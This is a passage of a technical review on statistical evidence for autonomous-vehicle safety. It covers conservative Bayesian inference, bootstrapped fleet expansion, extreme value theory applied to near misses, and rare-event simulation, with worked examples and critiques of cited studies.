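*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the missing mass to also include kinds that have too few examples in a data set. The blind-spot mass, B(τ), is the total probability of all kinds with fewer than τ examples, so B(1) is the ordinary missing mass. Higher values of τ come closer to Koopman's definition of an edge case, which includes situations that the training data under-represent.

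In the example driving log, Good-Turing methods estimate B(5) as

(1 × 69 + 2 × 17 + 3 × 9 + 4 × 5 + 5 × 4)/10,000 = 1.7 percent.

About one encounter in 59 would be of a kind that appears fewer than five times in the log, compared with one in 145 for kinds that never appear in it.

Pal and colleagues tested the idea on data from wearable motion sensors and hospitals. The sensor data set had 1,674 short recordings of 12 activities, such as walking and falling. The hospital data set had 275 admissions, which they sorted by diagnosis code. After they divided the activities more finely by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, B(5) was 94.9 percent in both data sets. They take this agreement as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning systems.

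The agreement is weak evidence, because B(5) depends on how finely the researchers define the kinds and how much data they have. In the hospital data, 94.9 percent is 261 of 275 admissions. The other 14 can include at most two diagnosis codes with five or more cases, which is expected when such a small sample covers many diagnoses. In a third data set, also from motion sensors, Pal and colleagues show that finer definitions increase the blind-spot mass. Defining kinds by tilt and intensity as well as activity raised their number from 14 to 78 in the same recordings.

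Pal and colleagues call their method a Good-Turing framework, but they calculated their results from the observed frequencies. This gives every unseen kind a probability of zero, so B(1) is always zero. Using Good-Turing would change B(5) only slightly, because it adds only the share of the data from kinds with exactly five examples. In the hospital data, that would raise the result to 96.7 percent at most. The recordings are also not independent. In the third data set, each lasts five seconds and overlaps the next by half.

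Pal and colleagues also derive what they call a ceiling on accuracy:

overall accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered kinds + B × accuracy on the others.

This is a weighted average, and it limits overall accuracy only if the system does badly on poorly covered kinds. If B is 95 percent but the system is 99 percent accurate on those kinds, its overall accuracy is at least 94 percent.

### Novelty is not harm

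Missing mass has the same limitation in driving, because it doesn't depend on how well the car handles new kinds of event. An unfamiliar street sweeper parked at the kerb contributes as much to it as an equally rare hole in a bridge. Missing mass also gives no information about failures in familiar situations, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

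## What can prior evidence add to failure-free operation?

Engineers who rely on a mileage bound set aside everything they knew about the car before the test began. They may have proved that its emergency stop works, or watched an earlier model drive for years. Bayesian inference lets them include such evidence. They express it as a prior distribution over the failure rate, update the prior with the test record, and calculate the probability that the rate is low enough.

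A safe car has almost no failures, so the choice of prior can determine the answer. If failures were frequent, the data would soon outweigh the prior.

### How the shape of a prior can decide the result

Suppose an assessor can defend only one claim about a car, that there is a 90 percent chance its rate of fatal failures is at most one per 10 billion miles. The requirement is 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one per 100 million miles, which is close to the death rate for human driving. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability distribution over all possible failure rates, but the assessor's claim doesn't determine how the other 10 percent of probability is spread over the higher rates.

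An exponential prior is mathematically convenient, and the 90 percent statement determines it completely. The probability that the failure rate is above the requirement is then 0.1¹⁰⁰, so the car passes without driving at all. The assessor could instead spread the remaining 10 percent evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between one failure per 10 billion miles and one per 10,000. The car would then pass after about 63,000 miles without a failure. A third prior fits the statement equally well but requires 75 million miles, and the assessor has no evidence for choosing among the three.

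Priors meant to represent ignorance also lead to different mileage requirements. A uniform prior requires 300 million failure-free miles, practically the same as under the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, requires 192 million.

In *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017) use a gamma prior for the failure rate, and the assessor chooses its mean and variance. If the mean is half the permitted failure rate, a small variance reduces the required testing. If the mean is 90 percent of the permitted rate, a small variance still reduces the testing, but a moderate one increases it. The variance represents how well earlier experience predicts the new system's failure rate, which Morton and colleagues leave to case-by-case judgement. An assessor with little basis for choosing the variance may therefore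 not know whether the prior should shorten or lengthen the test.

### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs no complete curve, because it uses whichever prior consistent with the assessor's few justified beliefs gives the lowest confidence in the claim. In their 2020 study of autonomous vehicles, Zhao and colleagues prove what that prior looks like when the assessor holds two beliefs:

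- The failure rate is at most ε, the developers' engineering goal, with probability θ.
- The failure rate is certainly no lower than a floor L, because a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect.

The car then drives n miles with k failures, and the assessor wants to claim that the failure rate is at most p, where p is greater than ε. Each mile is an independent trial with the same failure probability.

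We can find the worst prior in three steps. First, any probability between ε and p would support the claim, so the worst prior puts none there. Second, it concentrates the probability θ at a single rate g, chosen between L and ε to make the observed record as unlikely as possible for a good car. Third, it puts the remaining 1 − θ at a single rate b, at or just above p, chosen to make the record as likely as possible for a bad car. The lowest possible confidence is therefore

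θ × gᵏ(1 − g)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / [θ × gᵏ(1 − g)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − θ) × bᵏ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].

The two-point prior is the least favourable one that the assessor's stated beliefs allow, so every other prior consistent with those beliefs gives at least as much confidence. The assessor can use it without believing that only two failure rates are possible.

Without failures, a good car is least likely to produce the record if its rate is as high as possible, so g = ε. A bad car is most likely to produce it if its rate is as low as possible, so b = p. Setting the confidence to c and solving for n gives, very nearly,

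n = ln[c(1 − θ)/((1 − c)θ)]/(p − ε).

In the example, θ is 0.9, c is 0.95, ε is 10⁻¹⁰ and p is 10⁻⁸. The logarithm is ln(2.11), or 0.747, and dividing it by 9.9 × 10⁻⁹ gives 75 million miles, compared with 300 million under the rule of three.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Failure-free miles for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 75 million |
| 80% | 157 million |
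| 50% | 297 million |
| 10% | 519 million |

If the assessor's prior confidence is 50 percent, the prior evidence saves almost no failure-free miles. If it is 10 percent, the car needs more miles than the rule of three requires, because the assessor must allow for a 90 percent chance that the car's failure rate is just above the limit.

The reduction in test miles depends heavily on the prior being right. A car with a failure rate just above the limit has a 47 percent chance of completing 75 million miles without a failure, and a 5 percent chance of completing 300 million. The shorter test would therefore pass nearly half of such cars, which assessors can accept only because they believe the car's failure rate is probably far below the limit.

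CBI also can't support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however long the test runs. The assessor has said only that the rate is probably at most 10⁻¹⁰, and a rate of exactly 10⁻¹⁰ fits that belief.

The method is more practical when the requirements are less strict. Zhao and colleagues suggest using it for farm and industrial vehicles that work in restricted areas. If the goal is one failure per 10,000 miles and the limit is one per 1,000, a prior confidence of 90 percent that the vehicle meets the goal reduces the test from about 3,000 failure-free miles to 830.

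### What one failure does to the prior evidence

A single failure can turn the prior from a help into a hindrance. The worst prior now assumes that a good car almost never fails, because this makes the observed failure as surprising as possible for such a car. In the example, g therefore drops to the floor, L. If L is one failure per quadrillion miles (10⁻¹⁵), as Zhao and colleagues assume, the required distance is

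[ln(10⁻⁸/10⁻¹⁵) + 0.747]/10⁻⁸ = 1.69 billion miles.

If a fatal failure came just after the 75-million-mile test, the developer would need another 1.61 billion miles without a failure to regain 95 percent confidence, which would take RAND's hundred cars about 74 years. The classical limit for one failure requires only 474 million miles.

The result depends strongly on the floor. The total falls to 996 million miles with a floor of one failure per trillion miles, and to 541 million with a floor just below the engineering goal. With no floor, the car can never recover from a failure, because the worst prior assigns zero probability to a good car failing.

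A floor of 10⁻¹⁵ is hard to justify from data. At the present rate, American drivers would take about 300 years to cover a quadrillion miles. Zhao and colleagues propose estimating the floor from records of accidents caused by hardware. Such records might show that even a car with perfect software would fail more than once in a quadrillion miles, which would justify a higher floor and a shorter test.

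The gap between the two methods grows with more failures. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, a fleet with 43 fatalities must show a fatality rate 20 percent below the human one. The classical method requires 5 billion miles, uniform and Jeffreys priors both require a little over 6 billion, and CBI requires 79 billion. Assuming that good cars fail only once in a quadrillion miles seems far too pessimistic after 43 deaths, but the assessor has given no evidence against it.

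### Conservative about what?

The worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another. Zhao and colleagues warn that assessors who reuse a prior because it seems cautious may get an optimistic result.

Suppose a car in the running example has driven 200 million miles without a failure, and an insurer wants the highest expected failure rate consistent with the prior beliefs. The possibility that the car is bad raises this expectation most if the bad car's failure rate is high enough to matter but low enough to make a clean record plausible. The worst prior therefore puts the remaining 10 percent of the probability at about one failure per 190 million miles, and the expected rate is 3.0 failures per 10 billion miles.

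If the assessor uses the same prior to calculate confidence that the rate is below one failure per 100 million miles, the result is 100 percent instead of the correct worst-case value of 98.5 percent, because this prior gives no probability to any rate above the limit. Using the worst prior for confidence to calculate the expected rate is also optimistic. It gives 2.5 failures per 10 billion miles, which is about a sixth too low.

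Salako and Muhammad (2025) call conservatism "relative, not absolute". It depends on the claim, the observed data, the stated beliefs and the statistical model, so an assessor must find the worst prior separately for each claim.

### Where could 90 percent confidence come from?

CBI avoids assuming an unsupported shape for the prior, but it can't correct a θ that is too high. The assessor must still justify 90 percent confidence that the system's failure rate is a hundred times lower than that of human drivers.

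Zhao and colleagues favour evidence about the simple safety monitor that can stop the car when the main software makes an error. Engineers can verify a small conventional program much more thoroughly than a neural network. The assessor would turn that verification into a probability by asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in the same way, proved free of safety faults over long use.

A monitor that stops the car whenever a solid object is too close can protect against some events that nobody foresaw, because it doesn't need to recognise the object. But it wouldn't stop the car for a flooded road, a closed lane with a wide gap between the cones, or a police officer's hand signal. Proving that the monitor meets its specification doesn't protect against dangers the specification omits. Stopping may also be the wrong response, as when robotaxis blocked emergency crews during the San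 Francisco power cut.

Even rare gaps in what the monitor can detect matter at these failure rates. Suppose the main software makes a potentially fatal mistake once in 100,000 miles. To meet the goal of one failure per 10 billion miles, the monitor can miss only one in 100,000 of those mistakes. If the monitor cannot detect one mistake in 1,000, the car fails at least once per 100 million miles, a hundred times the target rate.

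Earlier similar systems are better evidence about unforeseen events, because their driving records include situations that nobody thought to test. But by the rule of three, showing that one earlier system met the goal would take 30 billion failure-free miles, more than a hundred times Waymo's total. Several such systems would be needed for 90 percent confidence in the next. Laplace's rule of succession, which itself assumes a uniform prior, gives a probability of (m + 1)/(m + 2) that the next system will meet the goal after m systems in a row have met it, which reaches 90 percent after eight systems.

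Simulation can supply many more miles, and Morton and colleagues suggest using it as prior evidence. But simulated miles contain only the kinds of events that engineers have put into the simulator, either directly or through the data they used.

Experts may also provide θ directly. Salako and Muhammad, in their August 2026 paper, recommend eliciting such judgements with formal methods, which American nuclear risk assessments have used where data were scarce. These methods make the experts' reasoning easier to check and may reduce bias, but the experts can't know how many unforeseen kinds of event remain.

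An assessor can include doubt about unforeseen events in θ, but this can greatly lengthen the test. Suppose the assessor is 95 percent confident that foreseen situations account for no more than half of the failures that the goal permits, and 80 percent confident that unforeseen ones account for no more than the other half. The confidence that the car meets the whole goal is then at least 75 percent, but the assessor can't claim more without knowing how the two beliefs are related. With θ at 75 percent, the test takes 186 million miles, whereas an assessor who overlooked unforeseen events and used 95 percent would require no driving.

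For a system that faces a heavy tail of kinds of event, the main weakness of prior evidence is that verification and simulation mostly cover what engineers have thought of, whereas road miles sample unforeseen events in proportion to how often they occur. An assessor who substitutes prior confidence for miles therefore gives up some of the evidence that is hardest to get any other way. Strigini (2021), in slides that discuss the RAND calculation, advises considering all the evidence available before driving begins, but adds "and even then, it may be very hard".

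### Carrying evidence to a new version

Developers rarely keep the software fixed for 75 million miles. Zhao and colleagues therefore extend CBI to two versions of a car, A and B. The new belief is that B is no worse than A with probability φ. After A drives n(A) failure-free miles and B drives n(B), the worst prior has three possibilities:

- Both versions exactly meet the goal, with probability φ + θ − 1.
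- Both versions are at the limit, with probability 1 − θ.
- A is as good as a car can be and B is at the limit, with probability 1 − φ.

Multiplying each probability by the chance of the observed record gives the weights

G = (φ + θ − 1) × (1 − ε)^(n(A) + n(B)),
H = (1 − θ) × (1 − p)^(n(A) + n(B)),
J = (1 − φ) × (1 − L)^n(A) × (1 − p)^n(B).

The lowest confidence in version B is G/(G + H + J). Failure-free miles driven by the old version reduce H but barely affect J, because we would expect a nearly perfect old version to have no failures. Only miles driven by B can rule out the possibility that the update made the car worse.

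In the example that Zhao and colleagues use, the limit is the 2013 human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the goal is a hundredth of that. Version A has 90 percent prior confidence and has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95 percent confidence in the limit. The necessary miles for version B are then:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death |
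|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 177 million |

Zhao and colleagues give the last figure as about 170 million, but their formula gives 177 million.

If the assessor ignored A and tested B from the beginning, B would need 69 million miles, but only if the assessor were already 90 percent confident that B itself meets the goal. The two-version calculation doesn't assume this confidence in B, which is why it seems to require more driving at 80 percent. If there is strong prior evidence for B itself, the assessor should use that too.

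More miles by version A help only up to a point. At 99 percent confidence in the update, B needs no miles of its own once A has driven about 93 million. At 80 percent, B always needs at least 161 million, and its requirement rises slowly once A has passed about 360 million, because a failure-free record that long makes it more plausible that A was exceptionally good and B is worse.

Frequent updates weaken the argument further. If each of 12 updates has a 99 percent chance of being no worse than the version before, the chance that none of them makes the car worse could be as low as 88 percent. At 88 percent, the final version would need about 131 million further miles. The 99 percent figure may be too high for a large update, such as the one Waymo blamed for its cars driving past stopped school buses.

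Salako and Muhammad mention later work that combines the old version's record with some prior confidence that the new software has no faults. Combining them can support stronger claims when the new version has driven very little. But that confidence needs evidence, which will be hard to find for software that relies on machine learning.

### Letting a small fleet earn a larger one

No test fleet can quickly collect the evidence for a final safety claim, but a developer may need a more modest claim before allowing the next month of driving. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose releasing a system gradually. The developer starts with limited operation, uses the safe record to gain confidence about a limited period ahead, and expands only as far as the evidence allows. Salako and Muhammad explain that the method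 uses CBI to put a lower limit on the probability of completing that period without failure.

A formula in Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper lets us calculate an example. Suppose again that the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car meets the goal of one failure per 10 billion miles. Before any driving, the worst prior allows a 10 percent chance that the car fails almost immediately. After n miles without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next m miles is at most:

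| Length of the next stage | Highest chance of a failure |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the miles already driven | 0.4% |
| As many miles as already driven | 2.6% |
| Ten times the miles already driven | 7.3% |

These figures leave out the very small risk from a car that meets the goal. They depend on the ratio of future to past miles, so a million failure-free miles support the next million as strongly as 10 million support the next 10 million. A developer with a fixed tolerance for risk can keep doubling the total mileage as long as no failures occur.

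Bootstrapping is better at limiting the harm from a bad car than at identifying one early. A car that causes one death per 10 million miles, about ten times the human rate, has a 90 percent chance of completing its first million miles without a death. If the developer doubles the mileage at each stage and stops after the first death, the car has a 4 percent chance of reaching 32 million miles. If the developer instead allowed 100 million miles before the first review, the car would cause ten deaths on average.

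The first stage has to rely on the prior confidence alone, and if that confidence is mistaken, other road users bear the risk. A clean early record doesn't remove this problem, because a dangerous car would often produce one too. Safety drivers can make early driving safer, but a record in which they prevented accidents is evidence about the unsupervised car only if assessors also count the failures the drivers corrected.

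The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same as the fleet grows, but new cities and software updates can change it between stages. Some failures, such as the backlog of requests for help during the San Francisco power cut, appear only when there are many cars. Evidence from one stage applies to the next stage only where the new conditions resemble the old ones.

### When the record omits the type of failure

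A company's failure log may give only the number of failures and not their types. Salako and Muhammad's August 2026 paper shows that treating all these failures alike can produce far too much confidence, even when an assessor uses CBI to keep the result cautious.

The safety monitor in their example, which allows or overrules the car's planned movements, can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. The requirement limits the combined probability of these two errors per decision. The assessor is 90 percent confident that this probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and wants 95 percent confidence in a somewhat higher limit.

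As long as the monitor makes no errors, the assessor needs the same number of correct decisions whether or not the assessment separates error types.

The difference appears after an error. Suppose the monitor makes 900 billion correct decisions, which supports a limit less than 1 percent above the goal, and then raises one false alarm. If the log records only "one failure", a good monitor has a total error probability of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ under the worst prior. If the log records a false alarm, a good monitor under the worst prior can make nearly all its errors by missing dangers and almost never raise false alarms. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ for each type of error, the false alarm is then about 100,000 times less likely for a good monitor than in the coarse calculation.

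To regain 95 percent confidence, the monitor needs about 9 billion further correct decisions under the coarse calculation and more than 10 trillion under the detailed one. If the assessor has a floor only for the combined error probability, not for each type of error, confidence falls to zero and no number of correct decisions can restore it.

CBI is conservative only for the model and evidence the assessor puts into it, and the coarse calculation leaves out relevant evidence. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Popov that found a similar problem with a car's operating modes. CBI without the modes was sometimes more optimistic than a Bayesian analysis that included them.

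If nobody can recover the missing failure types, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest. With two unclassified failures, the assessor would consider three combinations: two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each.

These numbers count a monitor's decisions, not miles, and Salako and Muhammad chose the targets only for illustration. The worst case is extreme, because few engineers would expect an accurate monitor to have practically no false alarms. Evidence that good monitors have more false alarms than this would justify a higher floor. Raising the floor from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹¹ for each type of error would cut the required decisions to about 2.8 trillion, still about 300 times as many as in the coarse calculation.

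The classical mileage bound avoids this problem because it uses only the total number of failures. Failure types matter in CBI because the assessor's beliefs about them affect how surprising a given failure would be for a good system. An assessor who wants to use prior evidence therefore needs a detailed record from the first day of operation. A company that kept only totals may not be able to reconstruct the types after a failure makes them relevant.

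## Can near misses and simulation replace rare events?

A test without crashes still provides information about crashes. A car that stopped a metre short of the vehicle ahead came closer to a collision than one that never had to brake, but the rule of three and CBI count only failures and so ignore this difference. Engineers can extrapolate from measured near misses to collisions, or use a simulator to create dangerous situations on demand. Both methods can greatly reduce the driving needed, but only for dangers that someone can already measure or simulate.

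### From near misses to collisions

The simplest method assumes a fixed ratio, such as one collision per 20,000 near misses. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) objects that such ratios are difficult to keep stable and barely reflect how accidents physically happen. It credits Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) with an alternative based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates how often a quantity will reach levels higher than any on record.

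Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, explains the idea with sea barriers. Engineers may have only ten years of sea-level data but need a barrier that will last a hundred, so they fit a curve to the highest levels and extend it. For cars, a measure of closeness to a collision replaces sea level, and the value at which a collision happens corresponds to the top of the barrier.

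One common measure is time to collision. A car that is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second will hit it in 2 seconds if neither changes speed. Another is the brake threat number, which is the deceleration a car needs to avoid a collision divided by the most its brakes can supply. If the number is above 1, braking can no longer prevent the collision. The car above needs a deceleration of 10²/(2 × 20), or 2.5 metres per second squared, so if its brakes can supply 8, its brake threat number is 0.31.

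Analysts choose a threshold u and keep only the encounters whose highest value, X, exceeds it. If the threshold is high enough, these values approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the exact shape of the rest of the data, under fairly mild conditions:

P(X > x, given X > u) = [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ determines how quickly the values thin out just above the threshold, and the shape ξ determines how the tail behaves further out. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ). If ξ is negative, no value can exceed u + σ/|ξ|. Multiplying the probability of reaching the collision value by the rate of near misses gives the predicted collision rate.

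Suppose a car exceeds a brake threat number of 0.5 once per 1,000 miles, σ is 0.05, and a collision happens at 1.

| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss becomes a collision | Average distance between collisions |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 | No collisions, ever |
| −0.05 | 1 in 1.05 million | 1.05 billion miles |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 22 million miles |
| 0.05 | 1 in 3,300 | 3.3 million miles |
| 0.10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million miles |

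Raising the shape parameter from −0.05 to 0.05 increases the predicted collision rate more than 300-fold. The curves for these two values are hard to tell apart using only the near misses, because they differ mainly far beyond the threshold.

A million test miles would produce about 1,000 near misses. If the best estimate of ξ is zero, the 95 percent interval for the distance between collisions runs from roughly 3 million miles to more than a billion. Even the lower end is about ten times the 333,000 miles that the rule of three would support after a million miles without a collision. This gain depends on the same curve continuing from near misses to contact, an assumption that can't be tested with a record that contains no collisions.

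The threshold also affects the result. If it is too low, ordinary braking distorts the fit, and if it is too high, too few near misses remain. Analysts often raise the threshold until the estimated shape stops changing, but Åsljung warns that finding a good value can be hard and often relies on experience.

### How the measure changes the estimate

Daniel Åsljung developed his method at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden with support from Volvo Cars. He used data from human drivers so he could check the results against crash statistics. In *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson compared a measure of closeness to the collision itself with a measure of closeness to the point where a collision becomes inevitable, and found the second more robust. In *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*,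 Åsljung and Fredriksson confirmed on a larger data set that the choice of measure significantly affects the conclusions.

A likely reason is that equal times to collision can represent very different dangers. For example, two cars may both be 2 seconds from a collision, one closing at 5 metres per second and the other at 25. The first needs to brake at only 1.25 metres per second squared, while the second needs to brake at 6.25, which is close to the limit of its brakes. The brake threat number reflects this difference, at 0.16 for the first car and 0.78 for the second.

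With the better measure, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, analysed a field test of 250,000 kilometres and found the estimates reasonable compared with crash statistics for rear-end collisions. However, when they fitted the curve to only a few of the most extreme events in the same data, the drivers appeared significantly safer than average. Åsljung's explanation is that they were trained test drivers. That may be right, but the crash statistics can't show which fit is better for these drivers.

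The way a threat measure is calculated can also affect how many failures it registers. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) reports simulations in which another car cuts in ahead. The usual brake threat number assumes that both cars will keep their current acceleration. A version calculated afterwards, from what the cars actually did, registered only a quarter as many failures.

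Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, applied the brake threat number to field data from Volvo cars. They combined several criteria to choose the threshold and estimated the mean time between failures with confidence intervals. These intervals account for chance variation in the near misses, but not for the possibility that the brake threat number is an unsuitable measure.

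A more basic problem is that some failures give no warning. The brake threat number measures the danger from objects ahead, so it would stay at zero while a car drove into a flood. If the car's sensors fail to detect a pedestrian, their log won't show a near miss with that pedestrian. Åsljung's 2017 thesis left the effect of sensor errors for later work, and his 2022 thesis says that a measure should register a threat in every type of situation that could lead to a failure. That is hard when many of those types are still unknown.

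Suppose engineers use near misses to correctly predict one collision per 22 million miles in ordinary traffic, but the car also hits an undetected object once per 2 million miles. The real collision rate is then 12 times the prediction. A million-mile test has a 61 percent chance of including no collision with an undetected object, so the engineers would probably not notice the error.

Extreme value theory may therefore be more useful as an alarm than as proof of safety, because an alarm can be valuable even if it misses some dangers that a proof would have to cover. Åsljung proposes monitoring near misses after release, and in a simulated trial his monitor stopped unsafe software much sooner than counting collisions did.

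### When the average loss is a poor guide

A predicted collision rate doesn't distinguish a scraped bumper from a crash that kills five people. Åsljung suggests future research on measures that include severity. The generalised Pareto distribution can also describe the losses from crashes, and its shape parameter then determines whether the average loss is finite.

When ξ is positive, the chance of a loss above x falls roughly as x^(−1/ξ). The average loss is the integral of this probability, so it is finite only if ξ is below 1. The variance depends on the integral of x times this probability, so it is finite only if ξ is below 1/2.

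If ξ is between 1/2 and 1, the average loss is finite but hard to estimate. Suppose every crash costs at least $10,000, the chance of a loss above x is (x/10,000)^(−1/ξ), and ξ is 0.9. The average loss is then $100,000, although half of all crashes cost less than about $19,000. The worst fraction p of crashes accounts for a share p^(1−ξ) of the total loss, so the worst one in 1,000 accounts for half of it. A record of 100 crashes has a 90 percent chance of containing none of these, and the average loss in such records is about $50,000, half the true value. The usual standard error understates the uncertainty because analysts calculate it from the same record, which lacks the extreme losses.

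If ξ is 1 or more, the true average loss is infinite, so the average of the recorded losses tends to grow as crashes accumulate. When ξ is 1.25, recording a hundred times as many crashes typically makes that average about three times as high.

Real losses have a limit, so the true average is finite, but it may depend mostly on where that limit lies. In the example with ξ at 1.25, the average is $159,000 if we cap losses at $10 million and $460,000 if we cap them at $1 billion. A record of 100 crashes has a 67 percent chance of containing no loss above $10 million, and we couldn't use such a record to tell which cap is right. These values of ξ are illustrative, not measured from autonomous vehicles.

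Developers can avoid this problem by reporting how often losses reach stated levels, such as any injury, a death, or five deaths. Each crash either reaches a level or doesn't, so one enormous loss can't distort the count. The mileage bound also applies to each level separately. If a fleet drives 300 million miles without a crash that kills five or more people, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is one such crash per 100 million miles, no matter how heavy the tail of severity is.

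Developers can also report the median loss, the loss that one crash in 100 exceeds, and the average loss with each loss capped at a stated amount. An insurer may still need the full expected loss, which requires an assumption about losses above the cap. It should show how its estimate changes with ξ and with the largest possible loss.

### Simulating dangerous cases more often

Simulation can supply far more dangerous situations than a road test. The plain method, known as Monte Carlo simulation, draws situations at random from a base distribution that represents ordinary traffic, and counts the failures. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, show why this is slow. If a run fails with probability p, estimating p with a typical relative error of ε takes about

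(1 − p)/(pε²) runs.

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10 percent requires 100 million simulation runs under simple random sampling, and almost all of them end without a failure.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous cases more common and then corrects for having done so. If situation x has probability p(x) in ordinary traffic and q(x) in the simulated runs, each failure in that situation receives the weight

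w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

Adding up the weights of all the failures and dividing by the number of runs gives an unbiased estimate of the failure probability in ordinary traffic, provided that q(x) is above zero wherever a failure can happen.

Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes hard in one run in 10,000, and the test car crashes in 1 percent of those runs and in no others. The failure probability is then one in a million. If engineers make the vehicle ahead brake hard in half of all runs, each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. 20,000 runs should then produce about 100 crashes, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0002/20,000, again one in a million. The typical error is about 10 percent. Without the extra braking, engineers would need 100 million runs to get the same error, 5,000 times as many.

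Gains are smaller when engineers don't know in advance which situations are dangerous. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested a complete driving system, including its neural networks, in a highway scenario. The method used earlier simulation results to focus later runs on dangerous situations, and was 2 to 20 times faster than plain simulation.

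Norden and colleagues then applied a related method, multilevel splitting, to OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from the company Comma AI. Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. To estimate a probability of one in a million, the program might keep the tenth of runs that came closest to failure, create variations on them, keep the closest tenth again, and continue for six steps. Multiplying one tenth by itself across the six steps gives one in a million. The method estimated one failure per 1,250 simulated highway miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods would need.

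OpenPilot had already driven more than 10 million miles on public highways. At the simulated rate, it would have failed about 8,000 times over that distance, yet Norden and colleagues note a lack of publicly discussed incidents. The simulated rate could still be right, because human drivers supervise OpenPilot and correct its mistakes, but the road record doesn't confirm it.

Multilevel splitting and extreme value theory both need a measure of closeness to failure, but the choice matters less for multilevel splitting. Åsljung used a version of it called subset simulation to test adaptive cruise control when other cars cut in. All the measures he tried gave estimates fairly close to the simulated system's actual failure rate, probably because the method uses only how the runs rank on the measure, not their exact values. *Data driven mid air collision risk modelling* (Figuet, 2023) proposes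 combining simulation with extreme value theory for mid-air collisions, whose probability can be too low to estimate by simulation alone.

A 2026 method by Elizabeth Dietrich and colleagues adds a formal upper limit on the failure probability. DNV, the company behind the work, describes three stages in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. First, a statistical model estimates the boundary between safe and unsafe situations. Engineers then draw most of their tests from the dangerous side and the rest from ordinary operation. Finally, they weight the results and calculate a limit that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9 percent. In simulations of adaptive cruise control and a small drone, the limits were tighter than those from plain simulation.

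Keeping some ordinary runs protects against a poor guess about which situations are dangerous. Without them, a failure that the targeted runs almost never include could have a weight in the thousands, and the estimate would jump when it appeared. If a tenth of the runs come from ordinary traffic, every situation is at least a tenth as common among the runs as it is in ordinary traffic, so no weight can exceed 10.

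### What the simulator leaves out

Importance sampling reweights the results to match the base distribution, so it can't correct errors in that distribution. If the base distribution contains no flooded roads, p(x) is zero for every flood, and so is the weight. Even if engineers added floods to the targeted runs and the car failed in every one, those failures would add nothing to the estimate until someone supplied a realistic frequency for floods.

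Suppose the kinds of event in the simulator cause one failure per 100 million miles, and the kinds it leaves out cause three. The true rate is then four, but the estimate from simulation will approach one. With 10,000 simulated failures, the estimate's standard error may be only 1 percent. Further runs would reduce that error without bringing the estimate closer to the true rate.

Engineers can use road data to check how much a simulator leaves out. Suppose a fleet logs 10,000 encounters in 10 million miles, and the simulator can't reproduce 50 of them. Those 50 make up 0.5 percent of encounters, or five per million miles. If the car handled all 50 correctly, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6 percent on the fraction of such encounters it mishandles. The kinds of encounters the simulator can't reproduce could therefore cause up to 0.3 failures per million miles.

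This is the same limit that the rule of three gives for 10 million miles without a failure. The simulation has therefore saved no road testing for the kinds of event that the simulator leaves out.

A simulation may also misrepresent the kinds of situation it includes. It may produce them at the wrong frequency, which engineers can correct by reweighting if they know how common each kind is on real roads. It may also lack fidelity, meaning that it doesn't closely reproduce what the car would experience and do. Betschinske and colleagues report that models of sensors, vehicles and surroundings are not yet accurate enough to reproduce the complexity of real driving, and that small errors in them can cause large errors in the result. Zhao and colleagues write that engineers lack rigorous methods for measuring fidelity and converting it into a level of risk.

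Track tests can reveal large errors in a simulator but not small differences in the rate of rare failures. If the simulator predicts that a car will mishandle one lane closure in 10,000, engineers might stage 300 closures on a track and see no failures. That result is consistent with the prediction, but also with a failure rate of one in 100. Confirming the prediction directly would take tens of thousands of closures, the kind of testing the simulator was meant to replace.

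DNV accepts that its limits hold only if the simulator and the operating distribution are realistic enough. Stating such assumptions lets other engineers check them, which makes the evidence more useful even when it isn't proof.

### Ten ways to shorten a road test

In their 2025 review, Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the distance that ISO 21448 requires. For each approach, they asked whether engineers can calculate how much testing it saves, what could make its results invalid, what is missing before anyone can use it, and how much access it needs to the system's inner workings. They rated the answers on a three-level scale and acknowledged that the ratings are subjective.

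| Approach | How it could save road testing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
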